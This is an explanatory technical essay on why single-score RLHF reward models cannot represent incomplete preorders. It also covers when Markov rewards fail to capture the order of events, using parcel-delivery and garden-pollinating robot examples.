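# Why RLHF reward models cannot represent preorders over temporal outcomes, and what an extension would require

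## What are reward models, preorders and temporal outcomes?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems do. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour but most people recognise it, such as writing a clear summary or making a simulated robot do a backflip. People compare outputs two at a time, a separate reward model learns from their answers to give every output a number, and the system then trains towards outputs with high numbers. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

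Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but a person comparing two ways a day could go may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. Mathematicians call such a pattern of judgments a preorder with incomparable pairs. The dispute is over whether RLHF, as people practise it, can learn such a preorder over sequences of events.

### From comparisons to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots without letting them see the game's or the simulator's own reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the procedure into three parts: collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimise a policy against the reward model. (A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action,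 or in a language model its next piece of text.)

Training a reward model starts with collecting comparisons. Christiano and colleagues (2017) hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose a clip, say that the two were equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers stored "equally good" as a label split evenly between the two clips and left the "unable to compare" answers out of the data. With a language model, the rater instead reads two answers to the same prompt, and often can't decline to compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the usual set-up as one in which the annotator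 must always choose.

Next comes the reward model, a learned function $r$ that gives each output one real number. To connect numbers with choices, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two outputs have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

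Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88 percent. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

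Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so minimizing the loss raises the scores of chosen outputs and lowers those of rejected ones.

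Reward models differ in what they score as "an output", and the difference matters when outcomes unfold over time. Christiano and colleagues mostly scored each step of a clip separately and added up the scores, so the $r_1$ in the formula was a sum of rewards over the observations and actions in the clip. Lambert describes a typical reward model for language as one that takes in the prompt and the whole answer and produces a single number at the end.

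In the third part the system generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so the usual goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the new policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, but Lambert notes that it solves the same optimisation problem. The assumption that one score lies behind the choices is still there, only less visible.

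### Four answers to a comparison

The notation $x \succeq y$ means "$x$ is at least as good as $y$". For any two outcomes $x$ and $y$, $x \succeq y$ can be true or false, and so can $y \succeq x$, which gives four possible combinations.

| Is $x \succeq y$? | Is $y \succeq x$? | Relation | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | $x$ strictly preferred | $x \succ y$ |
| no | yes | $y$ strictly preferred | $y \succ x$ |
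| yes | yes | indifferent | $x \sim y$ |
| no | no | incomparable | $x \parallel y$ |

A preorder is a relation of this kind that is reflexive, meaning that everything is at least as good as itself, and transitive, meaning that if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$. A preorder can leave some pairs unranked.

Suppose parcel delivery A is prompt and the parcel intact, B is late and the parcel intact, and C is prompt but the parcel dented. A customer who wants both speed and care, but has no rate for trading one against the other, prefers A to both B and C and leaves B and C unranked. This ranking is a preorder, but not a total one. Another customer puts condition first and uses speed only to break ties, which yields $A \succ B \succ C$. This is a total preorder because every pair is compared. A third customer cares only about condition, so they are indifferent between A and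 B and prefer both to C. This is also a total preorder, because total preorders allow ties.

Incomparability looks much like indifference when there are only two items, but a third can distinguish them. Suppose the first customer also considers a new delivery B′, which is intact like B but an hour less late, so $B' \succ B$. If the customer were indifferent between B and C, even this small improvement would break the tie, and transitivity would give $B' \succ C$. But this customer may well still find B′ and C incomparable, because an hour does not settle how lateness weighs against a dent. A single score cannot represent this incomparability, the fourth row of the table, because one number can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another.

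Decision theorists call the requirement that every pair have a ranking *completeness*. In learning from comparisons, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) explains that completeness and transitivity together give a total preorder, which a scalar utility then determines. It also notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose utility theorem underlies much of this work, themselves disputed completeness. Transitivity is less controversial, and all preorders satisfy it. Single scores have another known failing, which is separate from incomparability. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that the Bradley–Terry model cannot capture cyclic preferences, where people mostly prefer $y$ to $x$, $z$ to $y$, and $x$ to $z$. Allowing incomparable pairs does not fix this, because a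 preorder cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences either.

(Usage in the literature is loose. Strictly, a partial order is a preorder in which no two distinct items tie, but many authors write "partial order" for any preorder with unranked pairs.)

### Outcomes that take time

The deliveries above are described by their result. In many tasks, people care about how events unfold, including their order. The standard example comes from *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), which studies how robots should plan for a user whose preferences are only partly ordered. Bob grows tulips, daisies and orchids, and a bee robot pollinates them. The robot has limited battery, cannot pollinate in the rain, and must stay put when it meets a bird until the bird leaves. Tulips have the shortest life, so Bob cares whether the robot pollinates them first.

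As the robot moves through the garden, it produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes. Bob cares only about the trace, the finite sequence of relevant events, which here records which flowers the robot pollinated and in what order. If $t$, $d$ and $o$ stand for the three types of flower, the trace $td$ means tulips and then daisies. A temporal goal is the set of traces that satisfy a condition on what happens and when. Rahmani and colleagues write these conditions in LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces), a formal language with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". Bob has four goals. If the robot pollinates each type at most once, there are sixteen possible traces, and each belongs to exactly one goal.

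| Goal | What the robot does | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | tulips first, then at least one other type | $td$, $to$, $tdo$, $tod$ |
| $p_2$ | two types, starting with daisies or orchids | $dt$, $do$, $ot$, $od$, $dto$, $dot$, $otd$, $odt$ |
| $p_3$ | only tulips | $t$ |
| $p_4$ | only daisies, only orchids, or nothing | $d$, $o$, the empty trace |

(The verbal description of $p_2$ mentions two types, but the formula also admits a third afterwards.)

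Bob likes $p_1$ best and $p_4$ least. He ranks $p_2$ and $p_3$ between them, but these two are incomparable with each other. The example does not include his reasons, but a possible reason is that under $p_3$ only the short-lived tulips are visited, while under $p_2$ more of the garden benefits but the tulips are visited later or not at all.

Bob's preference over goals carries over to traces. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) reuses the garden and treats Bob as indifferent between two traces of the same rank. Of the 120 pairs that sixteen traces make, Bob strictly prefers one trace in 75, is indifferent in 37, and finds the two incomparable in 8. Those 8 pairs set $t$ against each of the eight traces in $p_2$. So a preference can be incomplete even when few pairs are incomparable. The robot may still face such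 a choice, since with a weak battery it could have to decide between making sure of the tulips and heading for two nearer flowers.

Rahmani and colleagues give two reasons a person might leave a pair of options unranked. The first, inescapability, is that people have to decide under time pressure and with limited information. The second, incommensurability, is that the options have no common basis for comparison. Their example is weighing minimal harm to one person against saving several lives. More time or better information might let someone rank a pair of the first kind, so a system that treated the gap as permanent would be wrong about its user. A pair of the second kind could stay unranked however long the person reflected.

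### The claim, and its two halves

The claim that RLHF cannot handle preferences like Bob's comes from the 2025 paper by Rahmani and Fu. Their discussion of related work divides RLHF into methods that learn a reward function from comparisons and methods that learn a policy directly. They write that most of these methods use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model (another name for the formula above), which assumes that the preference is a total order and that a reward function can capture it. They add that such methods "do not extend to learning a preorder over temporally evolving outcomes".

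Rahmani and Fu include the sentence about RLHF to explain why they built something new, and they do not prove it there. Their theorems address how hard it is to learn a preference automaton (a small state machine whose states carry Bob's ranks) from labelled comparisons, and when an algorithm will recover the right one. The sentence could mean that nobody had adapted the usual methods to preorders over sequences, which is a remark about the literature and can go out of date. It could also make a stronger claim, which needs an argument, that no method ending in a single reward function could express such a preorder, however much data it had.

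The statement that RLHF reward models cannot represent preorders over temporal outcomes combines a claim about completeness with a claim about time. The first is that a single score ranks every pair, so it cannot leave $p_2$ and $p_3$ incomparable ($p_2 \parallel p_3$). This problem doesn't depend on time, since it also arises with the first parcel customer's three finished deliveries. The second claim is that a reward model cannot represent the order of events, and this problem would remain even if every pair were comparable. If Bob ranked $p_2$ above $p_3$, his preference would be a total preorder, but $td$ would still belong to his best goal and $dt$ to his second best, although the robot pollinates the same two flowers in both. A reward model that gives tulips one fixed number and daisies another, and adds them up, gives the two traces the same score.

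It is far less clear whether every reward model shares that weakness. Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote that their undiscounted sum could be read as treating the human as indifferent to when things happen in a clip. In another footnote, they mention that a reward function could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations. A model with such a reward function could in principle score $td$ higher than $dt$. One half of the claim may well hold while the other fails, so each half needs its own evidence.

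Neither half is about preferences that change over time, although the phrase "temporally evolving" may suggest this. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* stresses that human preferences drift with experience, and that raters' preferences may shift even during a long batch of examples that training treats as independent. That is a real difficulty for RLHF, but it involves changes in the relation $\succeq$ itself. In the garden, the relation stays fixed and ranks sequences. Bob's preferences would change if he decided next spring that he cares most about orchids. They stay the same if he holds all year that tulips should come before daisies, though the robot still has to get the order right.

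## Why can a single score not express incomparability?

Let $u$ be any function that gives each outcome one real number, and read $x$ as at least as good as $y$ exactly when $u(x) \ge u(y)$. For any two real numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other, so this relation is complete and ranks every pair of outcomes. It is also reflexive and transitive, because $\ge$ is, so it is a total preorder. A single score therefore cannot exactly represent a preorder with even one incomparable pair.

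The proof holds for any $u$, whether it is a formula written by hand or a neural network with unlimited training data, and whether the outcomes are parcels or long sequences of events. In the usual reward model for language, as Lambert describes it, a small last layer turns the network's final hidden state, a long list of numbers, into the score. That list may well hold separate information about speed and about care, but the last layer merges the two into one number, so the score can't express incomparability however large the rest of the network is.

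Exact representation is a strict demand, though, and a reader may suspect that some looser use of scores would do.

### Why unranked pairs are not ties

The obvious repair is to give incomparable outcomes equal scores. The parcel customer who can't trade speed against care shows why it fails. Write $a$ for the late, intact parcel, $a'$ for the one an hour less late and $b$ for the prompt, dented one, which is incomparable with both. Equal scores would then mean

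$$u(a) = u(b) \quad\text{and}\quad u(a') = u(b), \quad\text{so}\quad u(a') = u(a).$$

But $a' \succ a$ requires $u(a') > u(a)$. So the scores either make $a$ and $a'$ equal, omitting the hour's improvement, or rank $b$ against at least one of them.

Philosophers call this pattern the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version R. Duncan Luce published in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. In Joseph Raz's example, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two can't have been equally good.

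In philosophy, the argument is meant to show that values really can be incommensurable, but some philosophers dispute it. Some reply that the person merely lacks information. Others, including John Broome, say that "at least as good as" is vague, so it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations holds. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they are related in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Which reply is right affects what a learner should infer when someone declines to rank two things. If the person merely lacks information, a total preorder lies behind the hesitation and some single score would represent it correctly, though nobody yet knows which. None of the replies makes $b$ exactly as good as both $a$ and $a'$, as the repair requires.

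One could instead keep the ties and give up transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) identifies the part of transitivity that the argument uses: if $x$ is strictly better than $y$, and $y$ is exactly as good as $z$, then $x$ is strictly better than $z$. Someone who rejects that step can rank all three pairs by placing $a'$ above $a$ and treating $b$ as exactly as good as each of them. An observer can't rule this ranking out if they know only that the customer has no strict preference between $a$ and $b$ and doesn't strictly prefer $a'$ to $b$.

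Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, prove that no real-valued function can respect both the ties and the strict preferences of a relation that contains a loop, such as $a \succeq b \succeq a' \succeq a$, in which at least one preference is strict. If the customer's "I can't compare them" is recorded as "equally good", a pattern that some score can at least respect (the construction comes below) becomes one that no score can.

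A subtler repair looks at closeness rather than equality. Suppose one outcome counts as preferred only when its score is higher by more than 1, and pairs within that margin count as unranked. Scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 for $a'$, $b$ and $a$ then give the right answer for all three pairs. One more improvement breaks the scheme. Let $a''$ arrive another hour earlier, with the customer still unable to rank it against the dented parcel. Now $a''$ must lie more than 2 points above $a$, since each improvement needs a gap of more than 1, while $b$ must lie within 1 point of both $a''$ and $a$. No number for $b$ does that. The margin also mixes true ties with incomparable pairs, since both fall inside it. (Luce used margins of this kind in 1956 for a different purpose, to model people who can't notice small differences.)

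The small-improvement problem doesn't arise in Bob's garden. If traces in $p_1$ score 2, traces in $p_2$ and $p_3$ score 1, and traces in $p_4$ score 0, the scores correctly represent all 75 strict preferences and all 37 cases of indifference. They are wrong only about the 8 pairs that Bob finds incomparable, which also get equal scores. The scores alone can't show which 8 of the 45 pairs with equal scores are incomparable rather than tied.

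The repair works here because $p_1$ beats both $p_2$ and $p_3$, and both beat $p_4$. In general, giving unranked pairs equal scores preserves every strict preference when any two outcomes with no strict preference between them have the same outcomes above and below them. A small change in preferences can break this condition. If Bob, within $p_2$, came to prefer visits to all three types of flower over visits to two, so that $dto \succ dt$, while the tulips-only trace $t$ stayed incomparable with both, equal scores would no longer work, as in the parcel case. They work in the original garden example partly because its four goals are coarse.

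### What a Bradley–Terry fit does with the gap

Nobody assigns RLHF scores by hand, so it matters what training does with preferences like the parcel customer's. Suppose raters with those preferences see the three pairs equally often and must always choose. They pick $a'$ over $a$ 90 percent of the time, the other 10 percent being slips. On the pairs that involve $b$ they have nothing to go on, so their choices split evenly. (The even split is an assumption, and people who have to choose may lean one way for reasons unrelated to the preference.)

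The data treat $a'$ and $a$ as mirror images around $b$, so the best Bradley–Terry scores have the form $s$, 0 and $-s$ for $a'$, $b$ and $a$. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins must add up to its recorded wins. For $a'$ this gives

$$\sigma(2s) + \sigma(s) = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4,$$

and the solution is $s \approx 0.576$. The rewards are therefore about 0.58, 0 and −0.58.

| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the fit predicts |
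|---|---|---|
| $a'$ over $a$ | 90% | 76% |
| $a'$ over $b$ | 50% | 64% |
| $b$ over $a$ | 50% | 64% |

The fit understates the one real preference and implies two that the raters don't have. More data wouldn't help, because these are the values the fit approaches as the number of comparisons grows. The fit also overstates how often the raters erred when comparing $a'$ with $a$, implying 24 percent when the actual rate was 10 percent. Benavoli and colleagues similarly write that forcing a fully rational person to choose between incomparable options can make them appear only boundedly rational.

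A simple test shows in advance that no score could have matched these data. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the test in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing one option divided by the chance of choosing the other. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two scores, so they sum to zero around any loop, such as from $a'$ to $a$ to $b$ and back to $a'$. An exact score exists if and only if the recorded log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Around this one, they sum to $\ln 9 + 0 + 0 \approx 2.2$.

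When the test fails, training still returns a Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this model is the one closest to the recorded choice rates, measured by average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The preferences that the fit adds to the raters' own therefore depend on which comparisons people chose to collect. If raters compare $a'$ with $b$ nine times as often as each of the other pairs, the predictions become 71 percent for $a'$ over $a$, 52 percent for $a'$ over $b$ and 69 percent for $b$ over $a$, even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

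Whatever the mix of comparisons, $b$ scores strictly between $a'$ and $a$, provided all three pairs appear in the data. When each pair is compared equally often, this order follows from average win rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks options as a Borda count does, by their average win rate against the others. In this example, $a'$ wins 70 percent of its comparisons, $b$ 50 percent and $a$ 30 percent.

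The ranking that a single score invents for incomparable pairs need not distort the real preferences. Suppose every pair appears equally often, all strict preferences are equally strong, and people split evenly on ties and on incomparable pairs. If $x \succ y$, then by transitivity $x$ does at least as well as $y$ against every third option, and $x$ also wins their direct comparison more often than not. So $x$ has the higher win rate and gets the higher score.

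Uneven data remove that protection. Suppose we add a parcel $b'$ that is prompt and less badly dented than $b$, so that $a' \succ a$ and $b' \succ b$, and every late parcel is incomparable with every dented one. Raters compare $b'$ with $b$, $a'$ with $b$, and $a$ with $b'$, each ten times as often as they compare $a'$ with $a$, and they never compare the remaining two pairs. As before, they choose the strictly preferred parcel 90 percent of the time and split evenly on incomparable pairs. The even splits bring the score of $a'$ close to that of $b$ and the score of $a$ close to that of $b'$. Since $b'$ scores well above $b$, the fit puts $a$ above $a'$. It predicts that people will choose $a$ over $a'$ about 75 percent of the time, although raters chose $a'$ in 90 percent of those comparisons.

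Xing gives another reversal, which does not require incomparability. Suppose people choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent of the time, and B over C 88 percent of the time. Every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C, yet the best-fitting scores put B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. In Xing's example, raters pay uneven attention, so they easily see the gap between B and C but not the larger gap between A and C. An even split in the data can therefore come from a near-tie, a large difference that the raters missed, or two options that they couldn't rank, and all three affect the scores in the same way.

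Developers could leave out the incomparable pairs, which Drago and colleagues describe as a common workaround. In the three-parcel example, that would leave only the comparison of $a'$ with $a$. The fit would then recover the 90 percent exactly, with a gap of about 2.2 points between their scores. But $b$ would have no comparisons, so any score for $b$ would fit the data equally well. The reward model would still give $b$ a score, based on whatever $b$ resembles.

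### What a single score can still do

A score can't reproduce an incomplete preorder, but it can be consistent with one. For a finite set of outcomes, let $u(x)$ be the number of outcomes that $x$ is at least as good as, counting $x$ itself. If $x \succ y$, then by transitivity $x$ is at least as good as every outcome counted for $y$. The count for $x$ also includes $x$, which the count for $y$ doesn't, so $u(x) > u(y)$. If $x \sim y$, the two counts are equal.

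For an infinite but countable set, list the outcomes as $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$ and give them shrinking weights so that the total stays finite:

$$u(x) = \sum_{n:\; x \succeq z_n} 2^{-n}.$$

The same argument still works. If the preorder is total, the formula represents it exactly, so every total preorder on a countable set has a utility function. If the preorder is incomplete, the formula gives what economists call a Richter–Peleg representation, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg. This is a function with $u(x) > u(y)$ whenever $x \succ y$ and $u(x) = u(y)$ whenever $x \sim y$. The definition places no constraint on incomparable pairs. A finite set of events has only countably many finite traces, so every preorder over these traces has such a score, however complex its conditions on order and timing.

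Sorting outcomes by such a score produces a linear extension, a total ranking that keeps every strict preference and ranks the pairs that were left unranked. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order, on a set of any size, has a linear extension, and the result carries over to preorders. Gorno and Monteiro cite a 1976 theorem by Kotaro Suzumura that covers incomplete relations, including ones that aren't transitive. A relation can be extended to a total preorder that keeps its strict preferences exactly when no chain of "at least as good as" judgments leads back to its start through a strict preference.

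A preorder usually has several extensions, and it doesn't determine which one to use. In the three-parcel case, $b$ can go above $a'$, level with $a'$, between $a'$ and $a$, level with $a$, or below $a$. All five positions are consistent with $a' \succ a$, and each adds a strict preference that the customer doesn't have. In Bob's garden, the counting recipe gives 16 to traces in $p_1$, 11 to those in $p_2$, 4 to the single trace in $p_3$ and 3 to those in $p_4$. It ranks $p_2$ above $p_3$ only because $p_2$ contains more traces. Scores of 3, 1, 2 and 0, in the same order, would also be consistent with Bob's preferences but would reverse that ranking.

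The preorder also can't be recovered from the scores. Suppose the prompt, intact parcel gets 2 points, the late one 1 and the dented one 0. These scores exactly describe the customer who puts condition first and uses speed to break ties, but they also respect every strict preference of the customer who can't trade speed against care. Seven different preorders on three parcels are compatible with them, including the one in which no pair is ranked. Gorno and Monteiro credit Mukul Majumdar and Amartya Sen with stressing in 1976 that when two outcomes have equal scores, the function alone can't show whether the person is indifferent or finds them incomparable. When the scores differ, it can't show whether the person prefers one outcome or finds them incomparable.

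With a linear extension as the score, the highest-scoring available outcome is never one that the person ranks strictly below another available outcome. This guarantee covers single outcomes, but a policy in an uncertain world produces a probability distribution over outcomes, so the guarantee doesn't settle whether one linear extension is good enough for choosing policies. Representing incomparability takes more than one function. *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022) sorts preorders by how well real-valued functions can capture them. Where one function is insufficient, it uses a family of functions, so that disagreement within the family can represent incomparability.

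On uncountable sets, even a total preorder may have no utility function. The standard counterexample is the customer who puts condition first, if condition and speed can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose $u$ represented that ranking. For each level of condition, the slowest and fastest deliveries would have different scores, with an interval between them. Intervals for different levels couldn't overlap, since any delivery in better condition beats any delivery in worse condition. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels and only countably many rationals. So completeness is necessary for an exact score but not always sufficient. This problem doesn't arise for finite traces from a finite set of events, because there are only countably many of them.

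### Cycles are a different failure

Single scores fail more completely on preference cycles, such as $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. Many scores respect the parcel customer's preorder, but no score can respect a cycle, because it would need $u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x)$. A preorder can leave outcomes incomparable, but transitivity rules out such cycles, since the first two preferences give $x \succ z$, which contradicts the third.

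Incomparability and circular preferences are easy to confuse in data, partly because statisticians split recorded log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a remainder they call "cyclic". The parcel data have a large cyclic remainder even though the majority choices don't form a cycle, since $a'$ beats $a$ and $b$ draws with both. This remainder shows that no single score generated the choice rates, but not that anybody's preferences are circular.

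Xing looked for the cyclic remainder in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties, which made up 31 percent of the comparisons, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part was 4.2 percent of the total, measured by squared log-odds. In simulations where a single score generated the votes, chance alone produced 2.5 percent on average and exceeded 3.5 percent one time in twenty. This is decent evidence against any single score for these win rates, but it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (the p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.06).

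The misfit is also small. The best score loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, about a twentieth of the roughly 0.07 bits lost in the parcel example. The votes are weak evidence about incomparability because they pool many voters and prompts and compare models rather than single answers, and pooling alone can produce a cyclic remainder. The test can also miss incomparability. If people split evenly between $p_2$ and $p_3$ and prefer $p_1$ to each of them 90 percent of the time, the log-odds around that loop sum to zero, so a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and records the incomparable goals as a tie.

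Several methods drop the single score to handle cycles. For instance, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) say in *REBEL* that their training method, which fits differences in reward between pairs of answers, can extend to intransitive preferences. A model that predicts each pair's choice rate separately could reproduce the parcel data's 90, 50 and 50 percent exactly. But it would still store the same 50 percent for a pair the customer finds equally good and for a pair the customer can't compare.

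## Does the order of events in time add a second obstacle?

Suppose Bob settles the one comparison he left open and ranks $p_2$ above $p_3$. His goals now form a total preorder, $p_1 \succ p_2 \succ p_3 \succ p_4$, so incomparability no longer rules out a single score. Whether a reward model can express this ranking depends on what it scores. Some models score each step and add up the results, while others score the whole sequence at once.

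### Adding up rewards step by step

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the state records only the robot's location, and the reward is $r_T$ for pollinating tulips, $r_D$ for daisies, $r_O$ for orchids and zero otherwise. The undiscounted sum of rewards is then $r_T + r_D$ for both $td$ and $dt$, so no choice of values can represent Bob's strict preference for $td$.

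Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With discounting, order does affect the total. If the two visits fall on consecutive steps, the difference between $td$ and $dt$ is

$$(r_T + \gamma r_D) - (r_D + \gamma r_T) = (1-\gamma)(r_T - r_D),$$

so $td$ scores higher exactly when $r_T > r_D$. This goes surprisingly far in Bob's garden. Take $\gamma = 0.4$, $r_T = 1.3$ and $r_D = r_O = 1$. If the robot makes its visits on consecutive steps from the start, every trace in $p_1$ scores at least 1.7, those in $p_2$ score between 1.4 and 1.68, the tulips-only trace scores 1.3, and nothing in $p_4$ scores above 1. All of Bob's strict preferences come out right.

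The success is fragile because the discount depends on the number of steps, which doesn't affect Bob's preference. If the robot waits one step for a bird and then visits tulips and daisies, its score drops from 1.7 to 0.68. That is lower than the score of 1 for a robot that starts at once and visits only daisies, one of Bob's worst outcomes.

A fixed discount also fails to represent some preferences that don't involve delays. Suppose a neighbour values daisies more than tulips but wants the tulips done first because they wilt sooner. She therefore prefers $td$ to $dt$, which requires $r_T > r_D$ under any fixed discount between 0 and 1. But she also prefers daisies alone to tulips alone at the same step, which requires $r_D > r_T$, so no such discount satisfies both preferences. Without discounting, $td$ and $dt$ have equal returns.

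A discount factor that varies with the event can represent her preferences. Let $r_T = 1$ and $r_D = 2$, and let the discount factor be 0.9 after tulips and 0.4 after daisies. Then $td$ scores $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ and $dt$ scores $2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.4$, while daisies alone still score 2 and tulips alone 1.

Even this more flexible scheme can't represent Bob's preferences. He is indifferent between visiting only daisies, visiting only orchids, and making no visit. No visit scores 0, so $r_D$ and $r_O$ must both be 0. Visiting daisies and then orchids ($do$) therefore also scores 0, whatever the discounts, yet Bob strictly prefers it to visiting only daisies ($d$). The second type of flower adds value for him only because he has already visited the first, and a reward that depends only on the current visit can't take the earlier one into account.

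### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments.

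One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Another has two states, left and right, and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose the agent passes through both states whatever it does. A policy's value is then one amount for its choice in the left state plus another for its choice in the right state. The two acceptable policies therefore have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be too.

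The theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and rewards, and a discount set by the environment. It compares policies by their value from the start state. Abel and colleagues also show that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward even when the designer can choose the discount too. Their polynomial-time algorithm either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures are not confined to contrived cases, at least in tiny environments.

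The phrase "partial ordering" in these results can be misleading, because Abel and colleagues only require the reward to respect the pairs that the designer lists. The reward may rank the remaining pairs in any way, so a score that adds a ranking between $p_2$ and $p_3$ would still meet this requirement. Their theorem therefore supports the claim about time, for Markov rewards, but has no bearing on incomparability.

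Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the side of rational choice. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a low, a middle and a high path, worth 100, 0 and 50. It may jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Once the values of a few routes with jumps are added, no Markov reward on the three paths with a fixed discount below 1 reproduces them all, and fitting most of them reverses the order of two of the paths. Nothing about the values seems irrational, so Pitis asked what rationality does require. From seven axioms he derived

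$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s', \Pi)],$$

where $U(s,a\Pi)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\Pi$, and $s'$ is the next state. The discount $\Gamma$ varies with the state and action and may even exceed 1, provided that the distant future eventually counts for less.

Pitis's second axiom, negative transitivity, serves as a completeness requirement. It requires that if $x$ is not strictly better than $y$, and $y$ is not strictly better than $z$, then $x$ is not strictly better than $z$. The parcel customer violates it, because they prefer one late parcel to another but do not rank the dented parcel against either. So the axioms that yield this reward exclude incomplete preferences even before time is considered.

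A reward can sometimes lead to the best policy even if it can't express the full ranking. Pitis also proves that if preferences satisfy his axioms and an optimal policy exists, then for any fixed discount below 1, some Markov reward makes the same policy optimal. That reward may still rank the inferior policies incorrectly, which matters if training stops before reaching the optimum.

### A score for the whole sequence

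A model that reads the whole sequence before producing a number does not have these limits. The construction with shrinking weights showed that a score can exactly represent any total preorder over finite traces from a finite set of events. For Bob's completed ranking, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four goals are enough.

The usual reward model for language is of this kind. It can in principle score an answer that puts a safety warning before the instructions above one that puts the same warning after them. Many reward models for robots and games work differently. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that models which take a single transition as input, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assume that a Markov reward can express the task. The claim that RLHF can't represent the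 order of events is right about such models when the state leaves out the relevant history, and wrong about a model that scores whole sequences. (The existence of a score doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A network may still handle order badly in practice, but more data or a better network can help with that.)

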